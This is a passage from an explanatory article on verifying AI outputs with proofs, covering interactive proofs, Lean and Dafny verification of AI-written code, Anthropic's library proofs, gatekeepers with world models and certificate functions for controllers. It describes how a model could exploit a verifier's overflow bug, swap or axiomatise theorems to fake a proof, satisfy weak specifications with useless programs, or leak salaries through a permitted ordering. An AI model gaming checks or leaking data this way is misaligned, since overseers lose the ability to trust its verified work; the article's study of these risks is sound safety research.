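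They tested both on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters. They measured how often the verifier accepted on 1,000 pairs of numbers that the network had not seen in training:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
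| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Proving an answer was much harder than getting it right. The verifier rejected 39.7% of the network's answers after plain transcript learning, although about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. Training with verifier feedback helped, but it took over a month on a single graphics processor. Showing the network the intermediate steps of the calculation during training worked better and took about 75 minutes.

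The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly until the remainder is zero. If the network had only learned to copy the first few steps, it could have proved answers only for pairs on which the algorithm finishes that quickly. It proved answers for other pairs too, so it had also learned something else. Nobody needs to know what else it learned, because the verifier checks the results.

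The experiment shows that training can work, but nobody needs a network for this task because Euclid's algorithm finds both the divisor and the certificate every time. For harder problems, there may be no such algorithm to produce the training examples. Developers can sometimes start from the solution instead, for example by multiplying two primes to make a factoring problem. Amit and colleagues warn that a network trained this way may learn patterns in how people constructed the problems rather than how to solve them. Their methods also require a separate network for each task. They prove that transcript learning reaches high verifiability, but only by assuming concavity, which they acknowledge does not generally hold for deep networks.

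### Learned verifiers

Amit and colleagues write the verifier by hand, which requires an exact definition of a correct answer. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day train the verifier as well as the prover. Theory can show that a stable outcome of the game between prover and verifier would be a valid proof system, but training may never reach such an outcome. The learned verifier is also a neural network, so showing that it never accepts a false claim would again require a proof about a network.

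*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly used these games in training, to make a model's outputs easier for a weaker verifier to check. Amit and colleagues report that a version of their second method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has since achieved state-of-the-art results with full-sized language models, and that others have applied it to medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics.

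However, the guarantee doesn't extend to the answers these models give users. In training, a verifier can compare an answer with one the developers already know. A user with a new question usually receives an answer with no certificate or check, so they benefit from better average accuracy but can't tell which answers are wrong.

A person could act as the verifier and question the model, but then soundness depends on how reliably that person spots mistakes. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, earlier guarantees for this arrangement assume an ideal verifier and independent rounds. Independence lets repetition reduce the error quickly, but someone who misses a flaw in an argument the first time may well miss it the tenth time too.

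### Turning a network into a program

A second approach is to use the network to discover a method, write the method out as an ordinary program, and then verify and run the program. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are valuable because they learn well, and that ordinary software could do the same job just as efficiently once the learning is done. A language model might write out what it has learned as code, but they worry that this could require an AI as capable as the ones people need to control, and so come too late. Their alternative is to have another AI extract the program from the trained network.

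Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried this on 62 simple tasks involving lists of numbers. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their software first finds a small network that makes no errors on the test examples and simplifies it. It then identifies clusters in the hidden states and the whole numbers or bits that each cluster represents. It searches for short formulas that describe how the state changes and puts them into a Python program.

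In the network that learned to add binary numbers, for example, the hidden states formed four clusters. These represented two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. The resulting program adds numbers one column at a time, the way children learn to at school.

The software produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. It succeeded on all seven tasks that required adding all or the last few numbers in a list, and on all seven that required copying the current number or an earlier one. It also rediscovered three simple laws of motion. It failed on all five tasks that required finding a minimum, a maximum or the most common number, and on all three that required dividing a binary number. Sometimes the hidden states were too noisy, and sometimes the network stored information as a continuous quantity instead of in clusters.

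The 52% success rate is higher than it would be on a random set of such tasks, because Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly. They also proved only one of the 32 programs correct. They translated the binary addition program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it correctly adds any two ten-digit binary numbers. A computer could have tested all of the roughly one million such pairs, but the same kind of proof could cover longer numbers, for which testing every pair would be impossible.

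Code can also be hard to understand. One program that summed the last five numbers began with values such as 198, −11 and 483 and combined them in ways that are hard to follow. After further simplification, it just stored the last five numbers and added them.

This approach has an advantage over the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, which have to allow for everything in the network that the explanation leaves out. Here the program runs in place of the network, so a poor explanation leads to a program that fails its check. The check still needs a specification, which is easy to write for addition, but people often use a network precisely because they can't say exactly what the program should do. Michaud and colleagues call their work a modest first attempt and leave transformers and larger networks for future work.

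### Can people trust the verifier?

The second premise was that the verifier can be small enough for people to trust. The verifier for greatest common divisors would fit in a few lines of code. People could write another program to check the verifier, but then something has to check that program, and so on. A verifier that checks itself doesn't solve the problem. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) points out that an error could make it wrongly report that it is correct. This chain of checks has to end with something that people accept after reading it, which is why a short verifier is valuable.

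The third premise, that accepted answers have the specified property, can fail even when the verifier is short and its mathematics is right. Suppose the divisor verifier stores every number in eight bits. Such numbers go up to 255, which is enough for 212 and 159, and then start again from 0. A model could then output 1 as the greatest common divisor, with 29 and −29 as the certificate. The correct sum is 29 × 212 − 29 × 159 = 1,537, but in eight bits this becomes 1, because 1,537 is one more than six times 256. Since 1 also divides both numbers, the verifier accepts the wrong answer.

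Few people would stumble on those coefficients, but a network might find them in training. Verifier feedback rewards whatever the verifier accepts, so it will reinforce any output that exploits a fault in the verifier. Ordinary tests of a verifier are therefore weak evidence that it will withstand a network trained against it. Amit and colleagues expect a person to prove the verifier sound and to run it in a trustworthy environment. The proof would have to cover the code that actually runs, including how it stores numbers.

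### Which answers have cheap certificates

The first premise was that checking is easier than finding. How far this holds depends on the claim:

| Claim | Certificate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 8,051 is not a prime number | 83 and 97 | Multiply them |
| A van can visit these 100 addresses in under 500 km | The route | Add up the distances |
| No route through these addresses is under 500 km | None known that is always short | – |
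| This essay gives a fair account of the causes of the First World War | None | – |

The two claims about the van are opposites, but only the first has an obvious certificate. Proofs about networks have the same asymmetry.

Interaction helps in theory. As *State of the Art Report* (2023) notes, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that there is an interactive proof for every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. One such problem is confirming that no short route exists. But the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, and for many of these problems, no one knows how a real network could answer the verifier's questions in a reasonable time. For some easier problems, researchers have designed protocols in which the prover is also efficient.

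Tegmark and Omohundro argue that because a computer has only finitely many states, if there is no proof that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe. This is right in principle, because a check of every state would be a proof, but that proof could be far too long to write down. If a network finds no certificate, its answer may be wrong, or the answer may be right but its proof too long or too hard to find. The user can try again, use a slower method or do without an answer. A verifier that rejects nearly everything is sound, but people will be tempted to bypass it.

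Essays lack a certificate for a different reason, which is that nobody has an exact rule for what counts as a fair essay. The definitions from Amit and colleagues require such a rule. They also cover tasks with several correct answers and answers that are only approximately right, so the existence of many good essays is not the obstacle. A verifier could confirm that an essay has under 2,000 words and that every quotation matches its source, but the essay could still mislead readers by what it leaves out.

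Advice and plans also depend on facts that the verifier doesn't have. Given a plan for opening a restaurant, a verifier could check that the budget adds up and that no cook has two shifts at once. But to estimate whether the restaurant will stay in business, it would need a model of the world, including the customers.

Even a precise question about the world may have no certificate that a simple program can check. A network can judge from a camera image whether there is another car in the lane ahead, but the image is evidence only to someone, or something, that can recognise a car. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses checkable outputs both for AI with a specific function and for general-purpose AI. Bloomfield and Rushby want to trust the AI as little as possible and to guard it with simpler systems that engineers can assure by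 established methods. But they acknowledge that it is difficult to build guards for a self-driving car that don't use AI to see. They therefore recommend several layers of different guards, so that one can catch what another misses. They also call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

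## Experiments with proofs of AI-written software

A program is easier to check than an essay or a camera image because every instruction in it has an exact meaning. The obstacle to proving programs correct has been the amount of work. Researchers proved that CompCert, a compiler, correctly translates code into instructions for a processor. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the project behind the Dafny language, reports that the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. Language models can now do much of this work, so researchers have taken output checking furthest in software.

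### From a specification to an accepted proof

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts whole numbers. In Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, the specification could consist of two theorems about a program called `mySort`:

```
theorem ordered    (xs : List Nat) : Ordered (mySort xs)
theorem same_items (xs : List Nat) : Permutation (mySort xs) xs
```

Here `xs` is any list of non-negative whole numbers. The theorem `ordered` requires that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. The theorem `same_items` requires the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. Neither theorem specifies how the program works.

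The language model then writes the program. It might choose insertion sort, which sets the first number aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and puts that number back just before the first one that is at least as large. The model then has to prove both theorems. It can prove `ordered` by induction. An empty list is in order, and inserting a number in the right place keeps an ordered list in order. The model must prove the second claim for a number that goes at the front, in the middle or at the end.

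Lean turns the proof into a long series of elementary steps. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and that together they prove the theorem as written. If the model's proof omits the case where the number goes at the end, Lean reports that this case is still open, and the model can try again. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because a mistake only means another attempt.

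Lean has had bugs, but as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, people have written its kernel in several programming languages. They can run a proof through more than one version, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Lean can also check very long proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and it ran to roughly 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

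Even a perfect kernel can accept a proof that nobody should rely on. If the model can edit the whole file, it could replace `ordered` with an easier theorem, or add `ordered` as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Developers therefore also need to check that the theorems and axioms are still the ones they intended. Axiom, a company that used AI agents to verify parts of the cryptographic system OpenVM, uses a separate tool to check that the agents have not tampered with the theorems.

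Rocq, formerly called Coq, also has a small kernel. Dafny and Verus (a tool for Rust programs) rely more on an automatic solver. The programmer adds annotations, such as a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. For a sorting loop, the invariant might be that the first *k* numbers are already in order. The tool turns the program and its annotations into logical formulas, and the solver tries to prove them. Language models can help by writing the annotations, which, according to the Dafny post, require knowledge of logic that most software developers don't have. But people have to trust the solver and the translation into formulas, which together are much larger than Lean's kernel.

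### What happens when the specification omits a condition

The sorting program needs both theorems. These outputs for the list 3, 1, 2, 1 show what weaker specifications would allow:

| Requirement | An output that meets it |
|---|---|
| In order | The empty list |
| In order and of the same length | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, with the same values but any number of repeats | 1, 2, 3 |
| A permutation of the input | 3, 1, 2, 1 |
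| In order and a permutation of the input | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

Without `same_items`, a program could return the empty list every time and still have a correct proof that the kernel accepts. This program is easier to verify than a real sorting program, so verifier feedback could push a model towards it. A single ordinary test would reveal the problem, so programs that come with proofs are still worth testing.

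Even the full specification leaves out running time. A program that tries every possible order of the list until it finds a sorted one would satisfy both theorems. With 20 different numbers, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so at a billion per second the program could take 77 years.

### Benchmarks of verified code

Researchers call this kind of work "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from a loose description in English. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports how well nine language models did in three verification languages. The results below include DafnyBench, an easier test in which the program already exists and the model only has to get it through the verifier:

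| Task | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program and proof in Dafny | 76.4% (GPT-5) | 87.3% |
| Write a program and proof in Verus | 30.7% (GPT-5) | 46.8% |
| Write a program and proof in Lean (4,006 tasks from a set called FVAPPS) | 38.0% (GPT-5) | 41.8% |
| Verify an existing Dafny program (782 tasks) | 89.2% (Claude Opus) | 96.8% |

The tasks differ between rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the language. Dafny's solver probably helps, since the model has to find fewer of the proof steps itself. But Verus uses a solver too, and the models did much worse with it. The share of tasks that at least one model solved fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus when an English description was added to the formal specification.

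By May 2026, a model had solved nearly all the tasks in part of this benchmark. Yao's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), tested models on 423 of the Lean specifications. With the original procedure, Yao found that the newer models from US companies did about as well as the earlier ones when they answered without extended reasoning. He then let the models work as agents that could search Lean's mathematical library and respond to what they found. With up to 50 model calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved about 402 of the 423 (95.0%). Tools and repeated attempts therefore seem to account for much of the improvement. Lean's kernel makes no random choices, so the retries don't weaken the guarantee as they could with a probabilistic verifier.

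Yao also tried a tree search, in which one model directs several others and can return to an earlier point to try a different route. One version branched from unfinished proofs, and another branched from everything a particular agent had read and tried so far. The second version solved a wider range of moderately difficult tasks than a single agent and used less computation. The single agent did better on the hardest tasks, where working without interruption helped.

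These results apply to small, self-contained problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) contrasts them with Dalek Bench, in which a model has to complete proofs inside an existing project, using the project's definitions and without changing the trusted specification. Yao calls for harder benchmarks drawn from modern code. Max Tegmark, co-author of *Provably Safe Systems*, supervised his thesis, so the study is not independent of the people who proposed this approach to AI safety. That matters less than usual because checking a proof in Lean gives the same result whoever runs it.

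### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on 22 October, describes a much larger experiment in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which other programs use for jobs such as reading images or decompressing files. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in verifying programs. The authors include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had earlier worked on compact proofs about small transformers.

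The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests open-source software. Each test feeds its inputs into the library through a piece of code called an entry point. The test implies that no input should make the program crash, and Claude turned this specification into a theorem.

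Claude proved for 239 fuzz-test entry points that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and an assertion is a condition that developers put in the code to catch mistakes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test can only try a tiny fraction of them.

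The theorems are about the compiled code, the instructions that a processor carries out, instead of the source code that people wrote. A compiler bug therefore can't undermine the proofs. But the proofs depend on mathematical models of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a type of processor.

Rocq checked the proofs, which total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 per entry point. Nobody could review that much by hand, so an experiment on this scale is useful only if people can rely on the checker.

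Trying to prove that a program never crashes can also reveal how it could. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the project found hundreds of hidden bugs, some of which the usual tests had missed for years. In one, a counter could fall below its minimum during decompression, making the program write outside the permitted memory. Counters typically wrap around when this happens, as the eight-bit numbers did in the divisor example, so a program that should have no space left may behave as if it had plenty.

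Another bug, in an image decoder, only appeared with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzz tests mostly use far smaller inputs, so they are unlikely to find it. The theorems would not rule out a similar bug that needed an input of 70 megabytes, because that input would exceed their size limit. Other bugs included a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a logical error that let users get around a restriction on loading files.

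Claude repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs. The guarantee covers only the new versions, so people who still have the old ones don't benefit until they update.

As RBC-Ukraine reports, Anthropic stresses that verified software can still contain bugs, because each proof covers only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. The experiment was also limited to programs that run as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) and include all their library code in one file. Many real programs run several threads at once, which can interfere with each other in ways these proofs don't address. Most laptops and phones use different types of processor from the one in the experiment, so they run different compiled code, which would need its own proof.

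Like the sorting specification without `same_items`, the property allows useless programs. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, so it could satisfy the theorem. Anthropic presents its results as evidence that formal verification is no longer impractical for most real-world projects, and expects better models and reusable proofs to make it much cheaper. The results support this claim well for crashes and memory errors, where one simple rule suits almost every program, but less well for properties that somebody would have to specify separately for each program.

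A later experiment by Anthropic shows how much difference the specification makes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes tests on 21 known logic bugs, which make a program break one of its own rules, often without crashing. When Claude Mythos 5 tried to prove informally that the code was correct, it found eight of the bugs if it had to work out the rule from the code, and all 21 if the researchers supplied the rule. When the model instead reviewed the code as an agent, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it.

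Some Claude models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code, so memory may have raised these scores, but it is unlikely to explain the improvement because the model and the bugs were the same in both conditions. In separate tests, the researchers found a new bug in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before Linux runs them inside its core. That verifier does in practice what the output-checking proposal requires, though it is far more complicated than a proof kernel.

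### When AI also writes the specification

Several start-ups now hope to verify software in hours or days instead of years. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone first has to specify how the software should behave. Having a language model write the specification too would save time, but a mistake in the specification can then survive every later check.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026). A language model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's translation declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a theorem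 that Lean could correctly accept.

This mistake is hard to spot because the formal statement looks almost identical to the original. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Lean can detect the invalid translations automatically, but the 29% that were valid with the wrong meaning would pass unless somebody compared them with the original.

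A model can also write proofs that don't apply to the actual code. In many projects, it first writes a simplified mathematical description of the code, then proves theorems about that description. Researchers asked Claude to describe how a database called Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data on several computers consistent. Claude essentially returned the description from the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across several leading models, such descriptions scored almost 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but they base these claims on published tests.

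One way to close this gap is to prove theorems about the compiled code, as Anthropic did, which avoids a separate description of each program. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes another. The company used Rocq to study a model of the balance checks in its blockchain software and found a bug in the design before anyone had written the code. It later proved that the C++ function was equivalent to the model, so theorems about the model also applied to the function.

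### From application to silicon

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, tried to cover everything from a program to the chip that runs it. Over five weeks, he used consumer AI subscriptions to direct five AI agents, which produced a compiler, a small program for switching between tasks, and a processor design. He then sent the design to be manufactured through a service that puts many people's small designs on shared chips. Lean's kernel checked the proofs, and no person reviewed them. Hickey spent his time on designs, decisions and specifications.

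To make specifications easier to read, his method has the agents write a simpler statement alongside each formal specification and prove that it follows from the specification. The simpler statement may omit part of what the agents proved, but it can't overstate it.

The sorting example shows how this could expose a weak specification. Together, `ordered` and `same_items` imply that sorting 3, 1, 2, 1 gives 1, 1, 2, 3, but `ordered` alone would also allow the empty list. If the agents had left out `same_items`, they couldn't prove this result from the specification, and someone could look into why.

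Only part of the chain was verified in Lean. The design that Hickey first submitted had 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit, and only 288 of them (32%) came from designs that Lean had checked. The other 614 came from hardware code that the agents wrote directly. No general tool could bring such code into Lean, so Hickey relied on automatic equivalence checkers to confirm that later versions of the circuit matched earlier ones. The revised design that went to manufacture had 1,468 flip-flops, and he gives no comparable percentage for it. The paper also gives no evidence of how the finished chip behaves.

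Hickey also kept a numbered record of errors, which reached number 256 in two weeks of work on the mathematics. No incorrect proof got through the checking, but people and agents still had to catch plenty of other mistakes, including claims that were too broad and citations that were out of date.

Hickey does not claim that his results would generalise. He has worked on formal methods for decades, he was the only participant, and he had no comparison group. His experiment shows that an expert can now do in weeks a kind of work that used to take teams years, though on a modest design. An ordinary programmer may not be able to do the same, particularly since the tasks left to the human demand the most expertise.

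### What a verified program leaves open about its author

A proof about a program applies to the program, not to the model that wrote it. The model could still give dangerous advice in its next conversation, and an agent could delete a user's files while working on a valid proof. Yao mentions that agents have already taken destructive actions on computer systems and accidentally published sensitive information.

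A model could also do harm through the verified program itself, if the specification leaves enough freedom. Suppose a company uses a program to sort its staff records by surname and then publishes only the names. If three employees are called Smith, they can appear in any of six orders and the list will still be sorted. A program that listed the Smiths from highest salary to lowest would satisfy both sorting conditions, and anyone who knew it did this could tell which Smith earned most.

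The company can prevent this by requiring that people with the same surname stay in their original order. Each input then has exactly one correct output, so the list can't reveal anything about salaries, whatever the model was trying to do. The program might still leak information by taking longer when salaries are higher, but the company could specify a fixed running time too.

Few tasks can be specified this precisely. For example, a proof kernel could check that an email will not harm a customer only if someone had first described the customer mathematically.

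## Probability bounds that rest on a model of the world

A mathematical description of the customer would be a small world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to build such models of whatever an AI system can affect, so that a verifier can check the consequences of an output as well as the output itself. Those consequences are rarely certain, so the check usually gives an upper limit on the probability of harm. Researchers can already prove such limits for small systems they can describe with equations.

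### How a gatekeeper would work

A gatekeeper is a program that receives every action an AI system proposes and passes on only those whose guarantee checks out. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that designs DNA sequences for a synthesiser to make. The specification rules out sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and the world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. A gatekeeper would handle each request in three steps:

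1. The AI system proposes a sequence, with evidence that it is safe.
2. The verifier uses the world model to check that the probability of violating the specification is below a set limit.
3. If the check succeeds, the gatekeeper sends the sequence to the synthesiser. Otherwise it refuses the request.

Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society set the limit through public deliberation. They also suggest that approvals could expire, so a system would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it was checked again. It is easier to prove that a system is safe for the next hour than for all time, because the verifier has fewer possible futures to consider.

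World models can be more or less trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues grade them by how much safety each kind would provide if developers managed to build it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the training data and the design of the system contain hidden assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A trained system that generates models of cause and effect, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
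| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The proof about the sorting program is close to level 5, because the program sorts its list correctly whatever happens outside the computer.

Specifications have a similar scale, from 0 to 7. At level 2, people write a rule in English, and an AI system that nobody can inspect interprets it. At level 3, people write formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to define. Level 4 uses formal logic but relies on neural networks to recognise concepts such as "person". A level 7 specification would cover everything people might want in every context. On the verifier scale, the lower levels (1 to 5) are increasingly sophisticated tests, such as automated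 searches for inputs that make the system fail.

A high grade for one component can't make up for a low grade for another. With a level 10 verifier and a level 1 world model, people could read and check every line of a proof about a simulator that they had no particular reason to trust. But a system can use world models of different grades for different parts of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest stronger models for engineered parts, such as sensors, and weaker ones for people.

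### Where the number comes from

Suppose a controller tries to stop a machine from overheating. We model the machine's temperature as a whole number from 0 to 10. Each minute, the temperature goes up by one with probability 1/3 and down by one with probability 2/3. If it reaches 0, the machine has cooled down and the process stops. If it reaches 10, the machine catches fire. The temperature is now 3, and we want an upper bound on the probability that the machine ever catches fire.

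To do this, we look for a function *V* that assigns a number to each temperature and meets three conditions:

- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at least 1 in every unsafe state, which here means at 10.
- *V* does not rise on average. Whatever the temperature is now, the average value of *V* a minute later is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of *V* at the start. Researchers call such a function a certificate function, or a supermartingale, a name that comes from the third condition.

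We can see why this works by imagining that the clock stops if the machine catches fire. After any number of minutes, the average value of *V* is still no higher than it was at the start. This average is at least the probability that the machine has caught fire, because *V* is at least 1 if it has and at least 0 if it hasn't. The starting value of *V* is therefore an upper limit on the probability of a fire, however long we wait.

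For this machine, we can use *V*(*x*) = 2^(*x*−10), which equals 1 at a temperature of 10 and halves with every step down. Each minute, *V* doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3, so on average it is multiplied by 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. It therefore doesn't rise on average, and all three conditions hold. At a temperature of 3, *V* is 2⁻⁷ = 1/128, which gives a bound of about 0.78%.

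The true probability is 7/1,023, or 0.68%. The bound is slightly above this because *V* is still 1/1,024 at a temperature of 0, where the danger is over. The function (2ˣ − 1)/1,023 is 0 there and gives the exact probability.

Finding a certificate function can take ingenuity, but the verifier needs only a short calculation for each of the nine temperatures between 0 and 10 to check this one. The guarantee covers the machine's whole future, and the verifier doesn't have to simulate the machine to confirm it.

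### When the model is wrong

Suppose dust has built up in the cooling fan, so the temperature actually goes up with probability 0.4. The true probability of a fire from a temperature of 3 is then 4.2%, more than five times the proven limit. The proof is still correct for the machine in the model, but its limit doesn't hold for the real machine. A verifier with the right model would have rejected 2^(*x*−10), because the function would now rise by 10% a minute on average.

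Engineers can protect themselves by putting a range of probabilities in the model instead of a single figure:

| Assumed probability of going up | Certificate function | Proven limit from 3 | Highest true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1/3 | 2^(*x*−10) | 0.78% | 0.68% |
| At most 0.4 | 1.5^(*x*−10) | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| At most 0.5 | *x*/10 | 30% | 30% |

The last two limits hold even if the probability changes from minute to minute, as long as it stays within the range, but they are much higher. If the fan is clean, the engineers who allowed for a probability of 0.5 can only promise a risk below 30%, even though the true risk is 0.68%.

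Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way. The model would list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier would check that the system is safe in each case. This avoids needing an accurate theory of human behaviour, but a long list can rule out useful actions. If a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, the verifier can't prove that it is safe for a car to drive past at normal speed.

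The model might also fail in ways that no range covers. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε per step, and the system provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model, then it should do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. But someone still has to supply a value for ε, and it can't be derived from a proof about the model.

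Another safeguard is to monitor the system and switch to a backup if events don't fit the model. This works best when the model's errors are large or the system runs for a long time. To tell a probability of 1/3 from one of 0.4, with a 5% chance of error either way, a monitor would need about 560 temperature changes. A typical run starting from 3 lasts about nine minutes, so the monitor would need data from dozens of runs, and one of those could end in a fire.

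### Certificates for neural controllers

Real machines usually have more than eleven possible states. A robot's position and speed can vary continuously, and a neural network may control its movements. A suitable *V* is hard to guess for such a system, so researchers train a second neural network to act as *V*.

In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced a method of this kind for systems that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. It can train a controller from scratch, check an existing one or adjust one that fails the check. The guarantee has no time limit, and the method applies to any system that meets some mild mathematical conditions. They tested it on three control tasks.

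Training only makes it likely that the second network meets the conditions, so a verifier has to check that they hold at every state, and there are infinitely many states to cover. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) lists three ways to do this: automatic logic solvers, branch and bound, and checking points on a grid. The grid method requires a limit on how quickly *V* can change between nearby states. If *V* falls by a large enough margin at each point on the grid, it can't rise at the states in between.

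*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) tested a later version of the method on a simulated agent that must cross a square building with nine rooms without touching certain walls. The agent moves in small steps, each disturbed by random noise. Although two numbers are enough to describe the agent's position, a network trained to cross the whole building sometimes hit a wall, and the method could not prove any guarantee for that network.

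They then divided the journey into shorter trips between rooms, each with its own controller and certificate, and allowed up to four hours per trip for training and verification. The proven probability of success for a single trip ranged from 57.7% to 75.1%. The final route has three trips, with proven probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. The agent has to succeed at all three, so the guarantee for the whole journey is the product of these probabilities, which is only 33.0%.

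So the agent could fail two times out of three without contradicting the proof. It probably does much better, since it never enters an unsafe area in any of the journeys that Žikelić and colleagues plot. The guarantee is sound but far from tight, like the compact proofs about small transformers. It also weakens as tasks get longer. If each of ten stages has a proven success probability of 99%, the proven probability for the whole task is only about 90%.

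One way to improve such guarantees is to derive a tighter bound from each certificate. Žikelić and colleagues scale *V* to be at most 1 at the start and at least λ in unsafe states, which limits the probability of failure to 1/λ. They noticed that *V* can rise only by a limited amount in one step, so the system needs at least *N* steps to reach an unsafe state. If *V* also shrinks on average by a factor γ at each step, the limit falls to γᴺ/λ. In their example, with λ = 100 and γ = 0.99, *N* is about 200, and the limit drops from 1% to 0.13%.

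### How far the method scales

As with bound propagation, the number of pieces to check grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system. Dividing the range of each of ten quantities into ten parts gives 10 billion pieces. A full description of a drone's motion takes twelve numbers, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, obtained full guarantees for up to five quantities. Earlier methods usually train a certificate and then verify it, but this method combines the two steps. It divides the possible states into cells and uses interval arithmetic to calculate, for each cell, the most by which the certificate could violate each condition. The training objective is to reduce the total violation to zero. If the total reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and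 no separate check is needed. To save computation, the method splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells where it can. It can also train the controller at the same time, so that the controller becomes easier to certify.

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues check a random sample of states instead of every cell, which lets them handle at least ten quantities. The guarantee is weaker because, with high confidence, the certificate meets its conditions everywhere except in a small set of unknown states. More samples make this set smaller, but the argument for a limit on the probability of harm only works if the conditions hold at every state the system might visit. A controller could steer the system into the small set repeatedly, so the result doesn't by itself prove such a limit.

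All of these experiments start from known equations of motion and a known noise distribution. They show that a proof can cover a neural controller without anyone understanding the network, which was the aim of the output-checking proposal. They offer little guidance on how to get the equations for a system that interacts with people.

### Circuits, where the model is nearly exact

A computer chip is much easier to model, because its designers have already written a complete description of how it should behave. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) used learned certificates to prove properties of such descriptions. The work had funding from ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple works. Each proof shows that a property holds in every possible run of the circuit, rather than giving a probability that it holds.

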